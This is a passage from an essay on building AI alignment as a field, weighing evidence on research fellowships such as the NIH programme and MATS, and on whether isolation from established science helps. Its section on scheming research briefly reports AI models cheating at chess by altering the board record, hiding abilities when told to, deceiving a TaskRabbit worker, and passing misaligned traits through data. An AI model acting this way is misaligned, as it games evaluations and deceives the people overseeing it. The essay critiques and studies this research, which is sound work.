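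It is less clear that the term "platform" explains much. Li Vigni suggests that it also fits cognitive science and the social study of science, but he has not done the fieldwork to check. The term could describe almost any field that fails to become a discipline. Interviews with members also cannot show that a platform helps them. That would require comparing them with similar researchers who never joined.

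Founding a discipline was probably the wrong goal for the institute. Its search for a general theory produced little that other scientists could use, while several of its more successful projects gave established disciplines new methods or collaborators from other fields. For example, ecologists could judge the theory of blood vessels by the standards of their own field, whereas complexity science had never agreed on any. A separate department of complexity might have made such exchanges less common.

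The drawback is that the field does little to support its young researchers. Dario Feliciangeli's *Living in Complexity* found that scientists at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, which opened in 2015, valued the flexibility but often struggled to "feel at home" in the field. The Santa Fe Institute's founders were mostly eminent scientists who could spend time on a new subject with little risk to their careers. Someone who has just finished a doctorate still has to persuade a department in another discipline to hire them.

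## Do fellowships produce researchers who stay?

Few students at the Santa Fe Institute's summer schools could build a career on complexity alone. Alignment does much of its recruiting through fellowships, which usually last longer than a summer school. It therefore matters whether fellowships create researchers or mainly select people who would have joined the field anyway. The best long-run evidence comes from American doctors during the Vietnam War.

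### Research as military service

In 1953 the NIH started the Associate Training Program, which brought recent medical graduates to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under NIH scientists. It also offered evening courses in basic science. The program counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War it attracted many doctors who had never planned a research career and who later called themselves the "Yellow Berets". About a fifth of eligible men applied in 1963, and perhaps four-fifths did in 1971.

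*Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975. (Azoulay also worked on the study of Hughes investigators.) All had passed an initial paper screening and gone to Bethesda for interviews; 1,929 joined and 1,146 did not. Researchers had assumed that the unsuccessful candidates' records no longer existed, until the NIH's archivist found boxes of their index cards in 2015. The team then used public sources to trace the careers of all but 13 applicants up to 2017.

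The differences between the two groups were large.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was mainly research | 69% | 46% |
| First job after training was academic | 76% | 57% |
| Average number of papers over a career | 77.8 | 37.3 |
| Average number of trainees who later won a major NIH grant | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Joined the biomedical elite (for example, won a Nobel Prize or entered a national academy) | 7.7% | 2.2% |

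Some of this gap existed before the programme began. The men who got in were more likely to have published already, to hold a doctorate in science or to have attended a leading medical school. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore used each applicant's estimated chance of admission to weight the comparison, much as in the Hughes study.

After this correction, attending raised the chance of starting in a research job by 17 percentage points and the number of papers over a career by 64 per cent. The effect on careers was still visible in the last jobs the men held, decades later. Azoulay and colleagues describe participants as twice as likely to choose research, but the rise was from 46 to 63 per cent, which roughly doubles the odds and increases the number of researchers by a little over a third. But the share of participants in research jobs fell from 69 per cent at the start of their careers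 to 52 per cent at the end.

The programme also led participants to publish a much larger share of their papers in basic science, and more papers that combined laboratory work with the study of a disease. Many of the men who missed out received research training elsewhere, and participants spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares NIH training with ordinary research training, and the gap between the two groups would probably have been wider if the alternative had been no research training.

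### Doubts about the interviews

NIH scientists met every applicant in the study and may have noticed curiosity or determination that wasn't in the records, so weighting couldn't correct for it. The men who got in had also applied to more of the NIH's institutes than those who were rejected, 3.9 on average against 2.9, which may mean they were keener on research.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that such interviews are poor at spotting talent. When the state made a Texas medical school admit 50 applicants the school had rejected after interviews, those students did as well as their classmates. Former NIH selectors recalled struggling to choose between young doctors who had done almost no research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on cancer genes, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her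 husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

NBER's summary of the study, *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), attributes the final choice of applicants more to the unpredictability of interviews than to hidden research ability. The researchers are more cautious and accept that selection may explain some of the results. Their most reassuring check covers only the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing when they applied. Interviewers had little evidence of these men's research ability, yet the estimated effect on their output was at least as large.

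A comparison by length of stay is less convincing. Men who stayed for three years or more later published 106 per cent more than those who never attended, while those who stayed for two published 49 per cent more. But the third year was optional, and NIH scientists had by then spent two years seeing who was good at research, so the men who stayed on may already have been the better researchers.

Two features of the period make the result hard to copy. The draft filled the NIH campus in Bethesda with able people who would not otherwise have gone there, and when it ended, the NIH could not fill its places. American medical schools were also growing fast, with faculty more than doubling between 1975 and 2005, so a doctor who left Bethesda wanting to do research could usually find somewhere to do it.

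### When rejected applicants find other money

A second study, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), deals with selection more directly but finds a smaller effect. It covers people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers scored each application, and the NIH generally funded the best ones until the money ran out. Applicants just above and just below the funding line should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their later output is good evidence of the award's effect. The study found that a fellowship led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20 per cent.

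The most likely reason for the smaller effect is that these awards changed recipients' lives less. Most applicants already had a research doctorate and a laboratory willing to take them, and those who missed the cutoff could often do similar work on another grant. The young doctors at Bethesda, by contrast, were choosing between research and treating patients, and the programme paid them and gave them an unusual place to work.

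The two studies also measure different things. Five years is a short time in a scientific career, and the advantage of Hughes investigators appeared only after four or five years. But the contrast suggests that it is useful to ask what any fellowship's rejected applicants do next.

### How alignment fellowships work

The best-documented alignment fellowship is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. It ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. Each fellow works with a mentor on a project in the mentor's area. The mentor usually works at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute.

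The summer 2026 MATS programme lasted 12 weeks and took place in Berkeley, London or online. It offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager who helped keep the project on track. The stipend and computing budget alone come to $27,000 per fellow. About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so the full cost of training one is considerably higher.

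Pivotal runs a similar nine-week programme in London. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and at least £2,500 for computing. About 70 per cent of recent fellows have continued on extensions of up to six months. Frontier AI companies also run fellowships. Fellows at Anthropic helped to discover "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A model that preferred owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only when the two models had the same base model.

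Competition for places has become intense. MATS admitted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for its sixth programme, in 2024, and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. With duplicates removed, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the tenth programme, an offer rate of 5.7 per cent. Pivotal typically accepts about 3 per cent. MATS is also growing, and moved to three programmes a year in autumn 2026.

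People in the field disagree about whether tougher selection has produced better fellows. Some complain that many recent MATS fellows are good at machine learning but cannot explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Defenders answer that mentors' ratings and technical test scores have risen, and that most mentors want fellows who can run experiments. Both sides could be right, because they are judging fellows for different jobs.

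### Where the fellows went

In 2024 MATS published a survey of people who had attended its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working in alignment. This figure combines the 49 per cent who had a job or internship with the 29 per cent doing independent research, which is often less secure.

Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, which implies that there were about 157 in all. The true share would be 36 per cent if every non-respondent had left the field and 90 per cent if they had all stayed. It is probably closer to the reported figure than to either extreme, but it may be lower than reported, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. A later MATS follow-up of fellows on the spring 2024 extension found less settled careers. About five months after the programme, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22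 per cent were doing some related work.

In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of alumni with publications thought that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak word, and people find it hard to judge what would have happened otherwise. MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, allowing more than one answer. It reports that half said independent research, 46 per cent said studying on their own and 41 per cent said a job at a technology company. Many fellows were clearly heading towards the field already.

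A new survey in 2025 drew 123 replies. At least half of the respondents from each cohort said they worked for an AI safety organisation. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to answer. When describing how the programme helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

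Skill was the most common answer, but the other three mainly describe help with getting hired. Azoulay and colleagues thought that skill explained much of the NIH programme's effect, partly because its alumni kept working in a distinctive way for decades. If a short alignment fellowship works more through references and contacts than through skill, it may affect who gets hired more than how many people can do the work.

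By the time it invited applications for summer 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows. It reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 per cent had co-founded an organisation. The 80 per cent figure is almost the same as in 2024, although the number of alumni has nearly tripled. This is encouraging, since it suggests that there have so far been enough positions in the field for them. But the figure may include fellows on long extensions, whose work in AI safety MATS itself pays for.

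Christopher Clay compiled *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. He used their public profiles, so he did not have to rely on people choosing to answer. About 80 per cent seemed to be working in AI safety. This figure is rough, because Clay extracted the information with AI tools and judged who counted without a formal definition. It also covers more than research, since the programmes include Talos, which prepares people for policy work, and Tarbell, which trains journalists.

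Clay found that 11.1 per cent of the fellows did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 6.9 per cent at MATS and 20.2 per cent at ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge. He thought this was inefficient because none of the programmes was designed to be much more advanced than the others. A reader replied that changing careers might take some people six months instead of three. Both views are plausible, but a fellow who moves straight to a second fellowship has not yet found a lasting job, and a count of people still in the field does not show this.

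He also estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams. For people who think those companies are creating the danger, these alumni count against the programmes and may outweigh several of their successes. The estimate is too rough to settle that argument. Some of the 30 might have joined the same companies without a fellowship, just as some of the 80 per cent would have entered AI safety without one.

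### Which research the fellowships back

Fellowships also influence what new researchers study. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected the projects and mentors listed by MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who had been applying for fellowships, labelled each project by research theme, such as mechanistic interpretability, and treated each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

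Lists like these are a good guide to what mentors want to supervise, but a weaker one to what fellows end up doing, because one project may attract several people and another none. They also tend to reflect what established researchers are working on now. For example, after two leading interpretability teams gave up on complete reverse-engineering for more practical aims, newcomers who trained with them would probably have learned the practical approach.

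MATS's admissions show that empirical research, which mostly means experiments on AI models, has the most places. Of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026, 107 had expressed interest in empirical research and 36 in theory, with some overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. There was no shortage of applicants willing to try theory, which 687 of the 2,203 had chosen.

A 12-week project suits an experiment better than a new theory. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written from inside MATS about a donation to another fellowship, makes this point about "Connectors", people who link theory to experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. It estimates that they need 12 to 24 months. MATS also chooses people to fit the interests of established mentors. This is a serious limitation in a field without a paradigm, because a programme can be very good at filling jobs in existing research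 and still do little to help people who would question that research.

### How many researchers a fellowship adds

Counting the alumni who stay in a field can overstate a fellowship's effect, because some would have stayed without it. Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people and 80 are still in the field five years later. Of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, 60 enter the field anyway and are still there after five years. If the two groups were equally promising, about 60 of the fellows would have stayed without the programme, so it added about 20 researchers.

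Now suppose that the programme costs $50,000 per fellow, or $5 million in total. That is $62,500 for each of the 80 fellows who stayed, or $250,000 for each of the 20 researchers the programme added. The table uses invented figures to show how the cost per added researcher depends on what happens to the people who narrowly missed out.

| Near-miss applicants who enter anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
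|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 80 | $62,500 |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | $125,000 |
| 60 of 100 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 75 of 100 | 5 | $1,000,000 |

A fellowship with an 80 per cent retention rate could cost $62,500 or $1 million for each researcher it adds, depending on how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway. A prestigious programme could look worse by this measure than an obscure one, because it attracts people with many other ways into the field. A less selective fellowship might keep only 50 of its 100 fellows, but if ten of 100 near-miss applicants entered the field, it would have added 40 researchers.

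Fellowships may also help the 60 fellows who would have entered the field anyway to start sooner or do better work. If each started a year earlier, the field would gain 60 years of research, compared with 160 years from the 20 added researchers if each stayed for eight. There is some evidence that fellowships speed up research. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of MATS alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent thought it had done so by one to six months.

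An average also gives little weight to rare successes. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation almost certainly would not exist without the programme. If he is right, one fellow led to jobs for many other people, and a comparison that counts him as a single researcher misses most of the gain.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Nobody has published a comparison of the later careers of alignment fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS has much of what such a study would need. In summer 2026 its mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. A researcher could take the few lowest-ranked applicants each mentor accepted and the few highest-ranked on the same mentor's waiting list, then compare their careers after one, three and five years.

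The researcher should use public records for both groups, as the NIH study did, because rejected applicants have little reason to answer a survey from the programme that turned them down. The researcher would also have to keep everyone in their original group. If someone on the waiting list later got a place, moving them to the fellows' group would remove one of the strongest people from the comparison group.

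Applicants just above and just below the admission line are likely to be fairly similar, because selection is imprecise. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tested two ways of scoring applications against the ratings that fellows later received from their mentors. Together, the two scores explained only about a fifth of the variation in those ratings. This understates how well the scores separate strong applicants from weak ones, because it covers only admitted applicants. But applicants near the admission line differ little in quality, so luck may play a large part in which of them get in.

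One programme would be too small to give a clear answer. Suppose the study had 40 people in each group, and 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other stayed. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 40 points. With 200 people in each group, the margin would fall to about nine points. At 40 people per group, MATS would need five programmes to reach 200, which would take less than two years at its new pace. It would then take several more years for careers to develop.

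An earlier stage of selection has more people to compare, but the comparison is less useful. MATS used scores for research skills, technical ability and soft skills to decide which summer 2026 applicants could apply to individual mentors. It let 804 people through and turned down 1,187. Only about one in six of the 804 received an offer, and those just above the cutoff probably had a worse chance. If passing the cutoff raised someone's chance of a place by 10 percentage points, and a place raised the chance of staying by 20, the share who stayed would be only two points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. Even with 300 people on each side, the margin of error would be about eight points.

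Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* records that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 26 per cent, had applied before. Others join a different fellowship. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would therefore show what an offer from MATS adds to the other routes already open to good applicants, as Jacob and Lefgren's comparison did for NIH awards. This would help a donor decide whether to pay for another 50 places at MATS, but it would not show what would happen if every fellowship closed.

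As with summer schools, choosing at random among applicants whom a mentor rates equally would make the comparison more reliable. Some mentors would dislike giving up the final choice, but they would lose little if the review scores are as weak a guide as they appear.

### Mentors and jobs

Even a perfect comparison between individuals could overstate what a fellowship does for the field. In the invented example, 80 fellows and 60 near-miss applicants ended up working in alignment. Suppose those were the only 140 jobs, and employers would have filled them all without the fellowship. Some fellows then took jobs that would otherwise have gone to near-miss applicants. The comparison would still show a 20-point advantage, but the programme would have added nobody to the field. Its only benefit would be that the people in those jobs were better prepared.

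How closely alignment resembles this situation depends on whether it lacks people, jobs or supervisors. It seems to have enough people who want to start. MATS turned away more than 2,000 applicants in summer 2026, and a rough estimate is that all AI safety fellowships together will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year. Geriatrics had the opposite problem, because it offered plenty of training places and qualifications but too few doctors wanted them.

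Supervisors are much scarcer. MATS has around 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each programme, but most of the mentors have another job. In the 2024 survey, 72 per cent of alumni said that their mentor provided a significant part of the programme's value or was the most valuable part. The least helpful mentors tended to be those with little time or experience. Doubling the number of fellows without finding more good mentors could therefore reduce what each fellow learns. Fellows may partly make up for this by teaching one another, since 82 per cent of alumni gave their peers one of these ratings.

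The shortage continues after the fellowship. Organisations with few senior staff look for people who can work without much supervision, which someone with three months' experience is unlikely to manage. AI may be making this worse. The agents Anthropic set to work on alignment failures can already run many of the small, well-defined experiments that used to be beginners' first projects. Newcomers now have to contribute something more, such as deciding which experiments are worth doing, which takes longer to learn.

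Some of the unfilled jobs are not research jobs. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost every entry programme aims at research, although most people in the field agree that other kinds of work are more neglected. Organisations struggle to find people who can run operations, manage research or lead a new group, and experienced founders are scarce. MATS responded in autumn 2026 by adding a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. It is too early to know whether a 10-week course can prepare someone for either role.

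Adding places on short fellowships will probably help less in 2026 than it did in 2022, when there were fewer programmes and rejected applicants had fewer alternatives. Longer placements would cost more per person, but they could turn some current fellows into mentors. Before any correction for selection, the NIH programme's alumni trained more than three times as many successful researchers as the men who did not attend. The alumni had two or three years at Bethesda to learn how to train researchers, and then posts at growing medical schools where they could take on trainees.

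## Does isolation from established science protect a young field or harm it?

Doctors who went from the NIH to medical schools worked among scientists from other specialties, who could question their results. An alignment fellow's mentor, first employer, funder and most readers may all belong to the same small community. Some people think this separation has protected alignment, because established scientists would have told alignment researchers to work on something else. Others think it has deprived the field of criticism it needs.

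### What separation gains and costs

A new question can look worthless by the standards of neighboring disciplines. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers who needed these academics' approval would probably have had to choose another subject. Mario Capecchi's reviewers similarly told him to drop his best idea.

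Working with familiar people also saves time. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for the research group Dovetail, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

This saving may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a group is about to start a 26-week project and could first spend two weeks asking specialists in a neighbouring field whether anyone has already done it. If the specialists would recognise a duplicate, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of duplication is above 1 in 13.

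People who share the same training and hopes also tend to miss the same mistakes, and outsiders have less reason to trust results that only insiders have checked. Hostile criticism can be useful. Horgan's attack on complexity science damaged the Santa Fe Institute, but it probably hastened the institute's move to narrower, testable subjects.

An organisation can be independent without being isolated. The Rockefeller Institute stayed separate from universities, but a board of eminent scientists read its laboratories' reports. Most members of the phage group worked in ordinary university departments.

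### Muehlhauser's case studies

Muehlhauser's 2017 case studies for Open Philanthropy include some fields that gained support from neighbouring fields and others that came into conflict with them. He looked for cases that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, mostly by reading or skimming published histories.

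His main finding was that people have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. He did not calculate how often, and because he favoured well-documented cases, the usual methods probably look more reliable than they are.

Muehlhauser's best example of a group that benefited from a period of isolation is neoliberalism, a movement to revive free-market ideas. In 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, where sympathetic thinkers could develop their ideas while most governments favoured a larger role for the state. When economic crises discredited the dominant approach in the 1970s, neoliberals had an alternative ready. But Muehlhauser suspects that the movement succeeded mainly because its policies benefited businesses and rich people, who could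 pay to promote them; few sciences have supporters with so much to gain.

Law and economics spread through direct outreach to the legal profession. Its chief organiser, Henry Manne, ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and by 1990 two-fifths of US federal judges had attended one.

### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after they die, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Robert Ettinger, a college physics teacher, popularised the idea in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and supporters froze the first person in 1967. Muehlhauser puts the number of people frozen by 2015 at only about 250, and most scientists remained very sceptical.

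Cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue, were the scientists best placed to help cryonics. But according to Muehlhauser, cryonicists sought publicity before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of cryobiology. Cryobiologists resented that an unproven practice got more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly thought it was attracting a lot of money.

According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists went well beyond ordinary criticism. They called cryonicists frauds until they were threatened with a lawsuit. They passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for posts in their professional societies and changed the rules to keep new ones out. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Muehlhauser warns that Darwin may be biased. People also had good reason to distrust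 cryonicists after it emerged in 1979 that a cryonics society in California had let several bodies thaw.

Cryonicists lost more from the quarrel than cryobiologists did, because they needed the cryobiologists' knowledge. Alcor, one of the main cryonics organisations, later replaced ordinary freezing with vitrification, which cools tissue into a glassy state without forming ice. Cryobiologists had developed the method for embryos and organs.

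### Drexler, Smalley and the assemblers

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology had a similar quarrel with chemists. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed tiny machines called assemblers that would build objects by placing molecules exactly where a design required. He described a possible route through protein design in a 1981 scientific paper, but became famous through *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book in which he promised great abundance and warned that self-copying machines might consume the living world. He published a detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, six years later.

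Also in 1986, Drexler and Christine Peterson helped found the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, to prepare society for the technology. It has held conferences since 1989 and awarded prizes named after the physicist Richard Feynman since 1993. Some of the winners were mainstream scientists, including David Baker in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, who both later won Nobel Prizes in chemistry. The institute therefore had ties to established science. But it mainly discussed and rewarded research, and had no large laboratory to test whether parts of an assembler would work.

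Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley argued that an assembler would have to control many atoms around each reaction at once. Because its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

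In December 2003 Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler wrote that assemblers did not need fingers of this kind, because they would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let ordinary chemistry join them, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked what could do the same job for silicon or steel. Drexler said his machines would work without water and be more like a factory than a cell. Smalley thought this ignored how complicated chemical reactions are, and ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

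Neither could settle the argument, because nobody had built an assembler. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines could do, and recommended experiments.

By then most of the money had gone to other research. Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology.

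Muehlhauser thinks early publicity and rudeness towards neighbouring scientists may have stunted cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but he is very unsure. Reviving frozen people and building assemblers may simply have been too hard, in which case treating other scientists more politely would have changed little. Publicity also attracted some scientists. Smalley himself wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. A bigger problem may have been that both fields had few early results that neighbouring scientists could test and use. The phage group, by contrast, could offer biologists a way to measure mutation rates.

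### Why medicine accepted bioethics

Bioethics also began largely outside medicine, the profession its founders wanted to influence, and it annoyed many doctors. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over research on patients raised questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid. Theologians, philosophers and others began to work on these questions full-time. In 1969 the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, an independent institute in New York State. Two years later the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second centre, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

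When courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already spent years on the subject and written the textbooks. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. A course in medical ethics or bioethics was mandatory at 84 per cent of schools by 1984. Muehlhauser thinks funders probably played a major part in this change while spending only $10 million to $20 million, though he finds it hard to say how fast the field would have grown without them.

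He relies heavily on Robert Baker's history *Before Bioethics* (2013), which compares the United States with Europe. For most of the twentieth century the American Medical Association left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so no medical body could speak with authority when the new questions arose. British and Dutch medical organisations had kept control of the subject, and bioethicists there had much less influence. Europe had the same new technologies, so the comparison suggests that American bioethicists succeeded largely because the medical profession there had not taken charge of the subject.

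Cryonicists and nanotechnologists did not have this advantage, because cryobiologists already studied freezing and chemists already studied chemical reactions. Bioethicists also did not have to make a technology work. A court could adopt their principles without waiting for an experiment, and people still disagree about whether their influence improved medicine.

Alignment falls somewhere in between. Like bioethics, it took up a question that the established profession had mostly ignored. But to answer it, alignment researchers have to run experiments on neural networks and interpret their behaviour, and other scientists already had long experience with both.

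### Two groups studying the same models

The study of how language models work shows what can happen when a new community enters a field where others are already working. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history in *Mechanistic?* from the perspective of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers were already analysing neural networks by 2016, and in 2018 they started a workshop on the subject that quickly became very popular.

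Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, where the approach was new. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models. The community around this work attracted many people worried about AI risk, and MATS became one of the main ways to join. Until mid-2023 its members shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help others build more dangerous AI.

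Many NLP researchers did not know that this second community existed. When its members began submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were reinventing old methods and ignoring about five years of relevant work. Popular guides for newcomers often started their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

The history of "probing" suggests that newcomers could have learned from NLP researchers. A probe is a simple program that tries to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. NLP researchers found that without good controls, a probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and by 2019 they had proposed better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team later found disappointing, have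 some of the same weaknesses as the early probes. Closer contact with NLP researchers might have led the team to run practical tests sooner, though nobody can know.

The newcomers also made real discoveries. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, they help the model predict B. Earlier NLP work had mostly described such components one at a time, and the result excited NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the mechanistic community with making the subject popular and bringing in money and students. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the community's own defence that its detailed explanations give a deeper understanding of models than the older methods did.

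By 2024 the two groups had started to mix. NLP researchers were calling their own work "mechanistic". The newcomers were sending more papers to general machine learning conferences but still largely avoided the specialised NLP meetings, where reviewers knew the older work best.

### Scheming and the talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the more serious charge that insularity may have led researchers to believe things on weak evidence. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

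Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a young chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. By 1978 researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would act as an interpreter. But when Terrace recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he discovered that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

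Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming also rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and describe models as if they had human motives. One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In a well-known study of whether models hide their abilities, the researchers had told or trained the models to hide them, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

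In another study, models played chess against a strong program, and some cheated by altering the record of the board. The model o3 tried this in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which might have been just bad ones.

Summerfield and colleagues connect these problems to the community that did the research. A small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers, and its members already expected very powerful AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers had yet passed formal peer review. But they praise the field for releasing its data and code, and they say that scheming is a real possibility that deserves better research.

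Their criticism of the methods has held up better than the comparison. Apes never learned grammar, whereas AI models have become far more capable since 2025. The attacks on real computers that Lindsey mentions show that bad behaviour now also happens outside invented scenarios. Some experiments also have better controls now. Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, for example, gave much stronger evidence that such recognition affects behaviour than asking a model whether a transcript looks like a test.

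Terrace's example also suggests that useful criticism doesn't have to come from outside a field. He was an enthusiast who worked in it, and he found the error because he had kept full records and was willing to count what was in them. Melanie Mitchell and James Crutchfield did something similar at the Santa Fe Institute when they tested the "edge of chaos" idea. A fairly closed community can correct itself if some of its members want to test its favourite ideas and can publish what they find.

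### Why some researchers skip journals

Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) condenses several conversations he had with alignment researchers outside universities and companies. When he urged them to publish at machine learning conferences, they replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. He concluded that funders might have to make grants conditional on work that outsiders could read. More cynically, he added that not publishing protects a group from competition, because newcomers have to come to its members and more experienced people are less likely to show that it is wrong. He later explained that he was describing incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

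Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can read a public forum, whereas many journals charge for access. Another thought that preparing work for conferences could cut some people's technical progress by half or more. A third replied that people easily convince themselves they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly tell them that someone had already done the work.

A former neuroscientist who commented on the *Publish or perish* discussion preferred online forums to journals. He argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, while criticism in the comments under a post is quick and available to everyone.

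The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, had made a similar choice. In a 2018 announcement quoted by Pablo (2022), they said that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or conference, but an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. *The case for a journal of AI alignment* later argued for starting a journal. A commenter who had published in physics doubted that journals gave deep feedback, saying that the only useful comment they had received from a reviewer was about a typo.

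Peer review in machine learning is difficult and unpaid, and Transformer reports that more and more overworked academics leave it to ChatGPT. ICML, one of the largest conferences, has condemned the practice. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which serves a mainstream branch of machine learning, said that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it ends up choosing them for their availability and not necessarily their expertise. In October the journal began accepting papers year-round so that editors could find better-qualified reviewers.

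These are good reasons to doubt that peer review at a conference would catch every serious mistake, but weaker reasons to rely on forums. Even a quick discussion that is open to everyone may include nobody who knows the older literature. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win existing members' trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough, according to the site. The founders of a new Alignment Journal say that only the most popular posts tend to get deep expert criticism.

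### Is the gap closing?

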